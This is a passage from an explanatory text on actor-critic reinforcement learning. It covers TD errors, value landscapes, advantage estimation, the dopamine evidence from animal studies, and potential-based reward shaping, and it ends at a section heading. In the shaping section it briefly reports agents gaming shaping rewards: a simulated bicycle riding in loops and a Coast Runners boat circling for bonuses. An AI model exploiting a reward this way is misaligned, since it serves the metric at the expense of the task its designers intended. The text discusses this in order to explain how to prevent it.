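Once the critic has the correct values for the agent's policy, the Bellman equation holds in every state, so the TD error averages zero. Individual errors can still be nonzero if the policy or the task is random. Suppose the corridor agent steps left or right with equal probability. The correct values of states 1 to 5 are then 0.174, 0.212, 0.298, 0.450 and 0.703. From state 3, the TD error is about +0.107 for a step right and −0.107 for a step left. The actor can learn from these errors which step is better, even though they average zero.

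If the policy and the task are both deterministic, every TD error is zero once the values are correct, even if the policy is bad. For example, an agent that always steps left and never reaches a reward will correctly predict zero reward and get no learning signal. A TD error of zero means that events match the predictions, not that the agent is doing well, so the actor must keep trying other actions.

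Discounting also limits the feedback loop that worried Minsky, in which learned signals reinforce each other and grow. Suppose no reward is larger than R in size and no prediction starts out larger than R/(1 − γ). The target r + γV(s′) is then at most

R + γR/(1 − γ) = R/(1 − γ)

When predictions are stored in a table and the step size is at most 1, each new prediction lies between the old prediction and the target, so no prediction can exceed this limit. For rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 10. In a loop without rewards, predictions shrink towards zero. With γ = 1 there is no limit, so predictions in a loop that gives a small reward on every lap could grow forever. The argument also fails for neural networks, because changing one prediction changes others, as in the earlier example of a single weight that grew without limit.

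The critic can also unlearn a reward that no longer exists, as long as it keeps learning from primary reward. If the corridor's exit closed, an agent that pushed against it would stay in state 5 with no reward. The TD error would be 0.9V − V = −0.1V, where V is the value of state 5. With a step size of 0.5, V would fall by 5% per attempt and halve after about 14 attempts.

### Why V* has no local maximum short of the goal

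An agent that climbs the value landscape could in principle get stuck on a peak that isn't the goal. If reward comes only at the goal, correct values rule this out. Let the goal be the state from which the agent can collect the reward R and end the episode, like state 5 in the corridor, so that its height V* is R. Every action in any other state pays 0. The Bellman equation for the best policy is then

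V*(s) = γ × (the largest average of V*(s′) that any action gives)

for every state s other than the goal. Dividing by γ shows that the best action leads to an average height of V*(s)/γ. If V*(s) is above zero and γ is below 1, this is higher than V*(s), so at least one of the states that the action can lead to must be higher than s. Therefore s is not a local maximum, and since s could be any state with a positive value other than the goal, V* has no local maximum short of the goal.

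In a task with random outcomes, value rises only on average. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0.9 or a dead end worth 0. The expected value of the next state is 0.45. If this is the best action available and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the present state is worth 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. Half the time the agent goes downhill, from 0.405 to 0, but on average the value still rises by a factor of 1/γ.

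States with a V* of zero form a plateau, but no policy can reach the goal from them, so a slope there would not help the agent.

The argument holds for any policy, not only the best one. In a task with reward only at the goal, the value of any other state is γ times the average value of the states that follow, so if it is positive, at least one of those states must have a higher value. Correct values therefore have no local maxima except possibly at the goal. They can still have large plateaus of zero where the policy never finds the reward, even though a better policy would. False peaks in such a task must come from errors in the critic, which need separate treatment.

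### Rewards on the way and unknown consequences

If the task also has rewards or costs along the way, an agent that looks only at height can choose badly. Suppose it can take a reward of 0.5 and move to a state worth 0.4, or take nothing and move to a state worth 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the first choice is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.86 and the second 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The present state is therefore worth 0.86, which makes it a local maximum of V*, and the best move from it leads to the lower neighbour. Similarly, if a bridge with a toll of 0.5 leads to a state worth 1 while a free road leads to one worth 0.6, the agent will take the bridge, even though the bridge is worth only 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the road 0.54.

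In such tasks the agent should choose the action with the highest average of r + γV*(s′), the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This rule is optimal with or without intermediate rewards.

The rule also requires the agent to know where its actions lead. In the corridor, V* shows that state 4 is better than state 2, but not that a step right from state 3 leads to state 4. A backgammon program can work this out from the rules of the game. A robot may have to learn a model of its surroundings, or learn action values Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An actor needs neither because it tries actions and keeps track of which ones had positive TD errors.

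### Improving a policy that is not yet the best

The critic normally learns the values of the agent's current policy, and the agent can use these values to improve that policy. This follows from the policy improvement theorem. Let π be the current policy and Vπ its value function. If a new policy π′ chooses, in every state s, an action whose average r + γVπ(s′) is at least Vπ(s), then π′ has at least as high a value as π in every state.

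The condition says that following π′ for one step and then returning to π is no worse than following π throughout. Since it also holds in the next state, the agent can delay its return to π again and again. With all averages taken over what happens under π′, this gives

Vπ(s) ≤ average of [r₁ + γVπ(s₁)] ≤ average of [r₁ + γr₂ + γ²Vπ(s₂)] ≤ …

After n steps, the remaining prediction has a weight of γⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, leaving only the return from following π′ forever.

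Policy iteration alternates between computing Vπ exactly and switching every state to its best action under those values. If no switch helps, Vπ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, so π is optimal. Every earlier round improves the policy, and a finite task has only finitely many deterministic policies, so the process must eventually reach an optimal one.

In the corridor, suppose the agent starts with "always left", knows where every step leads, and keeps its old choice when actions tie. All the values are zero, but a step right from state 5 brings a reward of 1, so the first round changes that state's action. State 4 then has a neighbour worth 1, so the second round changes its action too. After five rounds the policy is "always right". A hill climber that scored each policy by its return from state 1 would measure no gain until the fifth round. Policy iteration crosses this plateau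 because it counts improvements in every state, including those the current policy never reaches. If the agent starts with the random policy instead, the values already increase with each step toward the exit, so one round is enough.

The theorem requires correct values and a comparison of actions in every state. An ordinary actor-critic system only estimates the values, and each update to a neural network actor changes its behaviour in many states at once. These updates are more like small steps on the policy landscape, so the actor can still get stuck at a local maximum.

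### Estimating advantages

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average choice in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the critic is correct, the advantage of action a in state s is the average TD error after taking a in s. In state 3 under the random policy, the advantage is 0.107 for stepping right and −0.107 for stepping left.

Dayan and Singh, in *Improving Policies without Measuring Merits*, note that an agent needs only these differences, or advantages, to improve its policy, and that they may be simpler to represent than values. In an undiscounted maze with a penalty for every move, the values range from 0 to the maximum distance to the goal, while the advantages might typically be only −1, 0 or 1.

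Advantages also make learning less noisy. A policy-gradient method adjusts the actor's parameters by multiplying each observed return by the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken. Subtracting a baseline, a number that depends on the state but not on the action, leaves the average update unchanged. According to course slides from McGill University, this is because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. Any change in the parameters therefore raises some probabilities by as much as it lowers others, and a number common to all the actions cancels out.

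Subtracting a baseline can greatly reduce the noise in the updates. Suppose an actor chooses between two equally likely actions, where the first always returns 11 and the second always returns 10. Its only parameter is its preference for the first action. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. Without a baseline, the updates are 5.5 and −5, which average 0.25, so the agent needs many samples to find out which action is better. With a baseline of 10.5, the average return, both updates are 0.25.

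The value function is a natural baseline, but the agent must still estimate the return. Choosing between a single TD error and the complete return minus V(s) involves the same trade-off between bias and noise as training the critic does. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced, allows a compromise. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2024) present it as an average of n-step estimates whose weights fall off exponentially, which favours shorter estimates because they have less variance. The average simplifies to a sum of TD errors:

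Â = δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

Here δ₁ is the TD error of the action itself, and the other δs are the TD errors of the steps that follow. The parameter λ has the same role as in TD(λ), and at λ = 1 the estimate is correct on average even if the critic is wrong. Programs compute the estimates backwards from the end of an episode, adding γλ times the next step's estimate to each TD error.

In the corridor's first successful episode, the actor strengthens only the last step if λ is 0. With λ = 0.8, it strengthens the final rightward step from each of states 1 to 5, by the same fractions as the eligibility traces in the earlier example. If the agent wandered first, the actor also strengthens recent wrong turns, and averaging out their effect takes more episodes.

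The values of γ and λ determine how far credit reaches without help from the critic. With the common choices γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a TD error 20 steps after an action has a weight of about 0.29, and one 100 steps after it about 0.002. If the reward is hundreds of steps away, early actions get almost no useful signal until the critic has learned to predict the reward from states closer to those actions.

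### Following the critic's slope

A robot's steering angle or motor force can take any value in a range, so an agent can't compare all its actions one by one. It can use the slope of the critic's predictions instead. Dayan and Singh used slopes over states. For smooth tasks with a known model of how actions move the agent, they learned the direction and steepness of the value landscape without learning its height. In their standard test problem, the policy was essentially optimal after four rounds of improvement.

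The slopes must form a possible landscape, so the rises and falls around any closed loop have to cancel. Dayan and Singh enforced this by building the slopes from a set of smooth bumps. They also noted that with a discount factor the height matters again, because the penalty for delay is larger in a more valuable state. In the corridor, the penalty for waiting is 0.09 a step in state 4 but only about 0.066 in state 1, although the agent's height doesn't change in either case.

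The deterministic policy gradient uses slopes over actions and needs no model. The actor is a function μ(s) that gives one action for each state, and the critic learns Q(s, a). The actor's parameters θ then change as follows:

θ ← θ + β∇μ(s)∇Q(s, a), with the slope of Q taken at a = μ(s)

The slope of Q over actions shows which way to change the action, and ∇μ(s) converts this into a change in the parameters. Suppose that in some state Q is 1 − (a − 0.3)², where a is a steering angle, and the actor currently outputs 0.1. The slope there is 0.4, so a larger angle would increase Q. If the angle itself is the parameter and β is 0.25, the angle moves to 0.2 and then to 0.25, approaching the best angle of 0.3. An actor that learns from TD errors would have to try angles at random and see which ones did better than expected, which takes many samples if a robot has dozens of motors.

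David Silver and colleagues proved in 2014 that if Q is correct and states are weighted by how often and how soon the policy visits them, the average of these updates is the gradient of the expected return. Under these conditions, the actor climbs the policy landscape using directions from the critic.

This requires more of the critic than ranking a few actions does. If the critic's predictions in the steering example had a ripple of 0.01 × sin(100a), they would be off by at most 0.01, but their slope could be off by as much as 1, enough to reverse the true slope of 0.4. The agent must also add noise to its actions during training, because a critic trained on only one action in a state has no evidence about the slope there. If none of the actions the agent tries leads to reward, the correct Q is flat across them and gives the actor no direction in which to adjust.

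## Evidence from animal learning and dopamine recordings

Psychologists trained animals with learned rewards well before anyone built a critic. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have recorded a brain signal that resembles the TD error, the amount by which a reward plus the next prediction exceeds the previous prediction. The behavioural experiments show how strong learned rewards are and how long they last. The recordings are evidence about whether animals compute anything like a value landscape.

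### Working for clicks and tokens

In the 1930s, the psychologist B. F. Skinner let rats hear a click whenever food arrived, then gave them a lever that produced only the click. As *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* recounts, the click reinforced lever pressing even though no food followed. The rats had never earned food with the lever, so a habit of pressing it for food can't explain the result.

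Irving Saltzman reported a similar result with a maze in 1949. His rats first ran down a straight alley to find food in a distinctive goal box. He then put the same box at the end of one arm of a two-armed maze and a different box at the end of the other. Over 15 trials without food, the rats chose the arm with the familiar box more often than chance. Such tests have to be short because every visit teaches the rat that the box no longer holds food.

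Tokens avoid this problem because the animal can eventually exchange them for food. An article in Natural History describes how John Wolfe, at Yale, trained six young chimpanzees to use a slot machine that delivered one grape for each poker chip. In the study, published in 1936, the chimpanzees also lifted a weight to earn chips, and they waited much longer for food if they could hold a chip in the meantime. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite Wolfe's work as part of the evidence that chimpanzees respond similarly to a token and to the food it represents. In 1937 John Cowles showed that chimpanzees would also learn new tasks, such as which of two boxes to choose, for tokens that they exchanged later.

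### How long the effect lasts and how far it reaches

When food stops altogether, a rat pressing only for a click typically quits within a session or so. TD learning predicts this, since a critic lowers the click's value each time nothing follows it. But in 1957, Donald Zimmerman made a signal a less reliable predictor of water during training, and rats then kept working for the signal alone through repeated sessions. TD learning does not predict this, since a simple critic would give an unreliable signal a lower value and lose that value at the same proportional rate. One likely explanation is that an animal used to missing rewards takes longer to detect that they have stopped.

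Learned rewards can create new learned rewards, but only to a limited depth. In second-order conditioning, an animal first learns that a tone predicts food. The experimenter then presents a light followed by the tone, without food, and the animal starts to respond to the light as well. Ivan Pavlov could not produce third-order conditioning in dogs with food. He produced it with electric shocks, but could not reach a fourth order. Each pairing without food weakens the tone's learned value and gives the animal a chance to learn that the light means no food. This evidence supports Minsky's remark that chaining was hard to demonstrate in animals, but it points to lost value as the cause, whereas Minsky suspected an unstable feedback loop.

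Much longer chains are possible if food arrives at the end every time. In the 1960s a rat called Barnabus, trained at Brown University, climbed a spiral staircase, crossed a drawbridge, climbed a ladder and pulled a toy car towards itself, among other steps, before pressing a lever for food. Trainers usually teach such a sequence backwards, starting with the last action, so that each new step leads to a situation that already has value.

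Chained schedules test the same idea under more controlled conditions. A pigeon pecks a key until its colour changes, pecks the new colour until it changes again, and gets food after the last link. Lewis Gollub found in 1958 that pigeons on chains of five one-minute links almost stopped pecking in the early links. With a single colour throughout, they kept pecking. This makes sense if pigeons use the colours to tell how far away food is. With a discount factor of 0.5 per link, the five links have values of about 0.06, 0.13, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. A pigeon that sees one colour throughout can't tell the links apart, and their average value is about 0.39. The colours therefore provide a visible slope towards food but make the start of the chain look worse, so even correct learned values can be too low there to keep the animal pecking.

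### Delay reduction

In 1969, Edmund Fantino proposed that a signal's power as a reward depends on how much it shortens the expected wait for food. His delay-reduction hypothesis came from experiments in which pigeons pecked at two keys. Occasionally a peck turned one key a new colour, and the pigeon then waited for food on that key. The average delay was different for each key.

Let T be the average time to food from the start of the choice phase, and let t_A and t_B be the average times to food once colours A and B appear. If both colours shorten the wait, the predicted share of pecks on key A is

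(T − t_A) / [(T − t_A) + (T − t_B)]

Suppose the delays are 30 and 90 seconds, the two colours appear equally often, and the choice phase lasts 60 seconds on average. Then T is 60 + 60 = 120 seconds, the colours cut the expected wait by 90 and 30 seconds, and the pigeon should make 75% of its pecks on key A. With a choice phase of 300 seconds, the share drops to 55%. With 20 seconds, T is 80, so colour B means a longer wait than average and the pigeon should peck only at key A. Fantino found that the preference for the shorter delay weakened as the choice phase grew longer. He and Nancy Squires later added the overall rate of food on each key to the formula, because the original predicted equal pecking whenever the final delays were equal, even if one key gave food more often.

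Delay reduction, like the TD error, measures an improvement rather than a level. The two are proportional if each second of waiting lowers the predicted value by a fixed amount c. The prediction is then 1 − cT during the choice phase and 1 − ct_A after colour A appears, so the change is c(T − t_A).

Exponential discounting and delay reduction predict different preferences when the choice phase is long. If γ is 0.99 per second, food after 30 seconds is worth 0.74 and food after 90 seconds 0.40. As the choice phase grows very long, its own value approaches zero, so the changes in value approach 0.74 and 0.40. If pigeons divided their pecks in proportion to these changes, their preference for the shorter delay would never fall below 65%, whereas delay reduction predicts that it approaches 50%. Fantino's results therefore support a learned reward based on improvement more clearly than the usual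 form of discounting. TD learning also explains how pigeons learn the delays, which his hypothesis leaves open.

### Dopamine and the TD error

Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release in many other parts of the brain. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the firing of these neurons matches the TD error. Schultz had recorded it in monkeys that received juice. Suppose the juice is worth 1, a cue precedes it by a second or two, and discounting over so short a time is negligible:

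- Before learning, nothing predicts the juice. The TD error is 1 when the juice arrives, and the neurons fire in a burst.
- After learning, the cue raises the prediction from 0 to 1. The TD error is 1 at the cue and 0 at the juice, and the burst moves to the cue.
- If the juice fails to arrive, the prediction drops from 1 to 0. The TD error is −1, and the neurons briefly fall below their normal rate.

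The cue still causes a burst after training because the animal can't predict when the cue itself will come.

Many signals would rise with reward, so researchers looked for harder tests of whether dopamine firing reflects prediction errors. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes two, both with results that fit this account. In blocking, an animal that already expects a reward from one cue sees a second cue alongside it. The reward causes no prediction error, so the animal should learn nothing about the second cue. When the second cue later appeared alone, a missing reward caused no dip in dopamine firing, while a reward caused a burst. In the other test, an animal learns that a normally reliable cue brings no reward when an extra stimulus accompanies it. When the extra stimulus then appeared alone, a missing reward caused no dip and a reward caused a strong burst.

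*Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* (2012) tests whether dopamine firing causes learning, which a match in recordings cannot prove. It uses optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light, to imitate the rise in dopamine firing that natural rewards produce for about 200 milliseconds. The imitated burst was enough to reinforce an action without any other reward.

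### Ramps on the way to a goal

Some recordings from the striatum, a region that receives much of the midbrain's dopamine, show a steady rise in dopamine lasting several seconds, rather than a brief burst, as an animal runs towards a reward. This ramp looks like a direct reading of the value landscape, and several researchers have interpreted it that way.

The ramp is a puzzle for the TD account. Lloyd and Dayan (2015) pointed out in *Tamping Ramping* that earlier events predict the ramp, so it should not appear in a signal that contains only prediction errors. In the corridor, for example, once the values are correct, the TD error is zero at each step to the right, even though the change in value without the discount rises from 0.073 to 0.1 over those steps.

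Kim, Malik and colleagues (2019), in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, a preprint of work published in *Cell* in 2020, tested whether dopamine represents value or its rate of change. Mice watched a virtual corridor move past at a constant speed and received a drop of water near the end. Activity in the dopamine neurons' fibres in the striatum came to ramp up over the last three to four seconds before the goal. On some trials the researchers suddenly moved the mouse forward to a point 70% of the way along, from either far away or nearby. The long jump caused a brief peak 2.25 times as high as the peak of the ordinary ramp, and the short jump one 1.35 times as high. If dopamine represented value, both jumps should have produced the same level, because they ended in the same place. The pattern across conditions fitted the prediction-error account in 9 of 11 mice.

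When the researchers froze the scene for five seconds, the signal fell back to its baseline, although the mouse was still close to the water. This result is weaker evidence because the mouse may have concluded that the trial was over. Changing the scene's speed gave a cleaner test. The ramp reached a higher level at double speed and a lower one at half speed, though the mouse passed the same places. Jumps of equal length caused larger responses nearer the goal, which suggests that the value landscape gets steeper there.

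These results show that dopamine tracks the slope of the landscape better than its height, but they do not fully solve Lloyd and Dayan's puzzle. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* notes that the TD error is exactly a rate of change only when γ is 1. With discounting, values that have settled into the usual exponential curve still produce no ramp in the error. Proposed explanations for the ramps include memory lapses and uncertainty about position, which the animal keeps reducing using what it sees. However, de Jong, Liang and Lammel (2025) argue in a conference abstract, *Dopamine ramps encode discounted future value on a moment-by-moment basis*, that ramps do represent value.

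An animal can also learn to predict reward without showing a dopamine ramp. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) played mice an eight-second tone and gave them sugar water a second after it ended. Ramps appeared only when both the tone's pitch kept changing as the reward approached and the average gap between trials was 8 seconds rather than 55. After a switch between conditions, ramps appeared or vanished on the first day, but the mice licked in anticipation under every condition. Ramps also depended on the gap between trials when mice ran through a virtual corridor. Someone who looked for a value landscape only in dopamine ramps would therefore miss it in the trials with long gaps.

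### How rats update the values of places

Krausz, Comrie and colleagues (2023) recorded dopamine in rats that searched a changing maze for rewards (*Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment*). Dopamine pulsed briefly when the rats received rewards, in proportion to the prediction error, and when they found new paths. As the rats ran towards a reward site, dopamine rose with the value of each place they passed.

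Because the rats could reach the same sites by different routes, the researchers could trace how one reward changed the values elsewhere. Some of the change spread back gradually along the path the rat had taken, as in TD learning. But values also changed in places the rat had not just visited, which requires knowledge of the maze's layout. In the corridor, a TD learner gives state 1 a value only after repeated experience has passed value back to it, one state at a time. An animal with a map can work out much of that landscape after one reward, so its ability to find distant goals is not good evidence that TD learning alone would suffice.

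Petrova (2026), in *A new dual-process theory solves the mystery of dopamine ramps*, reports on a computational model that combines ordinary TD learning with learning that uses knowledge of the environment. The model is meant to explain why dopamine ramps develop soon after animals find a reward in a new place and then weaken with long training on the same route. It reproduces earlier recordings, so it still needs to be tested in new experiments that could prove it wrong.

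### Blocking the signal between a light and a tone

The recordings leave open whether a cue's own dopamine burst can drive learning about something else, as secondary reinforcement requires. Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) tested this with second-order conditioning in rats, in *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*. The rats first learned that a tone predicted food. The researchers then paired a light with the tone, without food, and silenced dopamine neurons during the change from light to tone. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* reports that the light was then less able to make the rats respond as if food were coming. Since no food was present in that phase, the tone must have driven the learning that the silencing disrupted.

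Maes and colleagues also tested whether the dopamine burst at the tone was the prediction itself rather than a prediction error. If it was the prediction, silencing it should make the expected reward surprising again and so reduce the blocking of a second cue presented with the tone. Silencing the burst did not reduce blocking. Without the burst, rats could still use the tone to predict food but could no longer learn about the light from it.

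It is less certain what the rats learn from the burst. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which artificial dopamine bursts helped rats associate earlier cues with the events that followed, but gave the cues no value of their own. A rat might respond to the light because the light has gained value of its own, as in simple TD learning, or because it brings to mind the tone and then food. The Maes experiment is compatible with both explanations, but only the first is secondary reinforcement in Minsky's sense.

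### Learning backwards from rewards to causes

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the TD account. They propose that when a reward arrives, an animal learns by searching its memory for events that preceded the reward more often than chance would predict, rather than by predicting what will follow a cue. In their model, called ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

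Suppose a cue occurs 10 times and a reward always follows it, but the animal also gets 10 rewards without the cue. The probability that a reward follows the cue (the forward prediction) is 100%, while the probability that the cue preceded a given reward is 50%. The animal doesn't need to learn the forward prediction directly, because it can calculate it with Bayes' rule by multiplying the 50% by the number of rewards per cue, 20/10.

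Jeong and colleagues compared the theories in eleven tests on mice. In one, mice with no previous laboratory experience received drops of sugar water at random, on average every 12 seconds. TD learning predicts that the dopamine response should be largest at the start and shrink as the mice come to expect rewards in that setting. The response grew instead, although the mice drank eagerly from the first drop. It was also larger after a longer wait, whereas TD learning predicts a larger response to a reward that comes early.

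In another test, when the delay between a sound and the reward rose from 3 to 9 seconds, the mice adjusted their licking, but their dopamine response to the sound did not show the noticeable fall that discounting predicts. When rewards stopped, the mice stopped licking well before the dopamine response to the cue disappeared. This gives some biological support to Minsky's worry that learned values may drift away from primary reward, though the mice's behaviour had already changed.

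The tests most relevant to a value landscape examine how value grows backwards from the reward. The dopamine signal did not move gradually from the reward to the cue. With two cues in a row, the responses to both grew together at first, whereas simple TD learning predicts that the response to the cue closer to the reward changes first. This is strong evidence against TD(0) but weaker evidence against versions with eligibility traces, which raised all five values in the corridor after a single success. In another test, the researchers suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward. Every mouse still learned the task, and the first cue still came to evoke dopamine. This seems to conflict with the result of Maes and colleagues, who also suppressed dopamine when the second cue began. One difference is that these mice received a real reward after the two cues, while the rats in the Maes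 study got no food when the light and tone came together.

Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every TD model, because a theorist can always propose a different set of internal states. The main reply, *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), proposes one to explain the results of its own experiment, which added rewards between trials. The added rewards weakened both licking and the dopamine response to the original cue when they came without warning, but weakened neither when they had their own cue. ANCCR, which looks back from rewards to cues, predicts a drop in both cases, because both kinds of added reward reduce the share of rewards that the original cue preceded. A TD model explains the difference if it also learns a value for the time between trials, since rewards with their own cue barely change that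 value and rewards without one raise it. If it rises from 0 to 0.3, a cue that raises the prediction to 0.9 is an improvement of about 0.6 instead of 0.9.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (January 2026) defends ANCCR by arguing that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as one. Every reward would then still have a cue before it, which would protect the original association. This is plausible, but it adds an assumption to ANCCR, much as the TD account needed one about the time between trials. Measuring how much the mice confuse the cues would help more than another fit to the same data.

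A February 2026 paper, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, reports a result that is harder for ordinary TD models to explain. Across many conditions, mice learned from each reward in proportion to the time since the last one. When rewards came ten times as often, mice learned about a tenth as much from each, so total learning per hour stayed the same. A TD learner with a fixed step size would learn more from more experiences. It could match the result by increasing its step size with the time between rewards, but the TD rule doesn't require this.

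Licking may not be a reliable measure of learned value. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (March 2026) reanalyses the experiment with extra rewards within the TD framework and finds that licking follows the dopamine response to the cue rather than the cue's value. If so, a mouse may lick less even though its prediction is unchanged. The argument over ANCCR therefore remains open, but it is about how animals compute learned signals, and Skinner's clicks and Wolfe's tokens reinforced behaviour whichever theory is right.

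### When animals seek the signal itself

In an ideal actor-critic system, an intermediate state attracts the agent only because it leads to primary reward. Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner who trained animals for shows and advertising, described animals that did not fit this pattern in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). A raccoon had to put coins in a metal box for food. When given two coins, it rubbed them together, dipped them into the box and pulled them out again. Pigs that carried large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" began to drop them, toss them in the air and root at them with their snouts. One pig took about ten minutes to move four coins about two metres, and got less food because of the delay.

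The raccoon handled its coins much as raccoons handle food, and the pigs rooted as pigs do when they feed. The Brelands concluded that instinctive feeding behaviour was displacing the trained behaviour. If the coins had simply gained value and become ends in themselves, that would explain why the animals wanted to hold them, but not why each species handled them differently.

In sign-tracking, a better-controlled example, pigeons peck at a lit key that regularly precedes food, even though pecking doesn't affect whether the food comes. In 1969, David and Harriet Williams arranged for each peck to cancel the food, and the pigeons still pecked on many trials. This is hard to explain with a simple actor, since a peck that cancels food should produce a negative TD error and become less likely. The prediction of food seems to trigger the pecking directly.

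Individual animals also respond differently to the same cue. When a lever slides into the cage shortly before food arrives, some rats approach and gnaw the lever, while others go straight to the food tray. Shelly Flagel and colleagues reported in 2011 that both types learned the relationship, but the dopamine response shifted from the food to the lever only in the rats that approached the lever. These rats also work harder than the others just to make the lever appear. A cue can therefore predict reward equally well for two animals even though only one of them seeks the cue itself.

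### Human preferences as critic values

In *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), Seth Herd, a researcher in computational neuroscience and AI alignment, suggests that what people call their values may be estimates of future reward from a critic in the brain, even when those values concern abstract ideas. In a person who values freedom, the concept of freedom would trigger dopamine release. Herd cites brain-imaging studies in which social approval and money activated the same region. He also cites a finding that monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to advance information about a water reward, even though the information could not change the reward. He acknowledges that most of the precise data come from animals making short, simple predictions, and that there is no direct evidence about abstract ideas.

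The argument matters to Herd because an AI system built this way might have its values in one component, which people could inspect and edit more easily than the rest of the network. But a critic that responds to ideas could reward daydreaming. Herd thinks it could learn to tell imagination from real plans, as a rodent learns not to expect food from a red light when a blue light is on too. Herd also equates values with dopamine release, but the teleport experiments suggest that dopamine tracks changes in value. Someone who has been free for years might then value freedom highly without a dopamine response to it.

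In the comments, one reader objects that a critic's response is not the same as a preference. Heroin would strongly excite most people's reward systems, yet most people don't want to take it. The reader argues that this reluctance is stored in the actor, trained by a lifetime of rewards, so a copy of the critic alone would leave it out. The reader adds that many learned rewards serve only to guide the learner towards useful behaviour, so they shouldn't be treated as final values.

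Herd replies that the critic also evaluates the outcomes people imagine before they act. Someone who thinks of heroin may also think of withdrawal and poverty, which the critic rates very low. He accepts that the actor controls much of behaviour but argues that the critic trained it, so the critic still ultimately controls behaviour, apart from errors of generalisation. Those errors are the main point of disagreement. An actor keeps its habits when the critic's estimates change, and it may apply them in situations the critic has never evaluated. Editing the critic would therefore change behaviour only when the person or program uses the critic's estimates to deliberate, or after enough new experience to retrain the actor.

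## Adding a designed shaping reward without changing the task

A critic learns nothing until the agent first reaches a reward, which may take too long in a long maze. A designer who knows something about the task can add extra rewards along the way. This is called shaping, a term from animal training that has a different meaning in machine learning.

Skinner's shaping means rewarding successive approximations. To teach a pigeon to turn in a full circle, the trainer gives food for any turn to the left, then only for a quarter turn, then only for a half turn, until only the full circle earns food. In machine learning, the designer usually writes a formula for a shaping reward and adds it to the primary reward throughout training. Nobody withdraws the early rewards, so the agent maximises the sum of the shaping and primary rewards. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), constantly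 adjusting rewards may be practical, even satisfying, with a pet or a child, but less clearly so with a robot.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. Randløv's Danish article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (1998) describes the balancing task. The agent received the bicycle's lean, two measures of how the lean was changing, the angle of the handlebars, and how fast they were turning. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling, and it fell about 500 times on average before it could ride for 1,000 seconds.

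A beginner gets feedback in every episode because it falls without trying to, but it won't reach a distant goal by chance, so the researchers rewarded progress towards the goal. *Expressing arbitrary reward functions as potential-based advice* (2015) recounts that the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect this reward forever. A full loop ends where it began, so it can earn net reward only if the agent gains more by approaching the goal than it loses by riding away.

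The five-state corridor can show the same failure. Suppose the designer adds 0.5 for each step right inside the corridor and subtracts nothing for a step left. With γ = 0.9, walking straight out gives a discounted total of 2.38, including the primary reward of 1, while pacing between states 1 and 2 forever gives 2.63.

Bonuses for useful events can go wrong too. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track made going in circles the best policy, according to DeepMind (2020). In an example from the Brown slides, a soccer robot earns a bonus each time it gets the ball, and these bonuses can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

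### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that avoids this problem. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the task's own discount factor. The theorem states that the optimal policies of the task with this extra reward are exactly those of the original task, whatever potential the designer chooses.

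The proof uses the same cancellation as the sum of TD errors. Over three steps, the discounted extra reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps. If the episode ends in a state with potential 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. If it never ends, the first term approaches 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the shaped return equals the original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent's choices don't affect Φ(s₀), so the policy with the highest original return also has the highest shaped return.

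In the corridor, let the potentials of states 1 to 5 be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The steps right then bring extra rewards of 0.16, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.10, and the step out of the corridor brings −1. The discounted sum of all five rewards is −0.2, which is −Φ(s₀). An agent that steps from state 1 to state 2 and back gets 0.16 and then −0.22, a small net loss after discounting.

Because this argument holds for bad policies as well as good ones, shaping lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, and every local maximum and plateau in the policy landscape stays where it was. A learner that waits for complete returns gains almost nothing from shaping, because the potential acts only as a baseline. Shaping helps a learner that acts on the next few rewards and predictions, because these differ from step to step even before the agent first finds the goal.

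### In what sense the form is necessary

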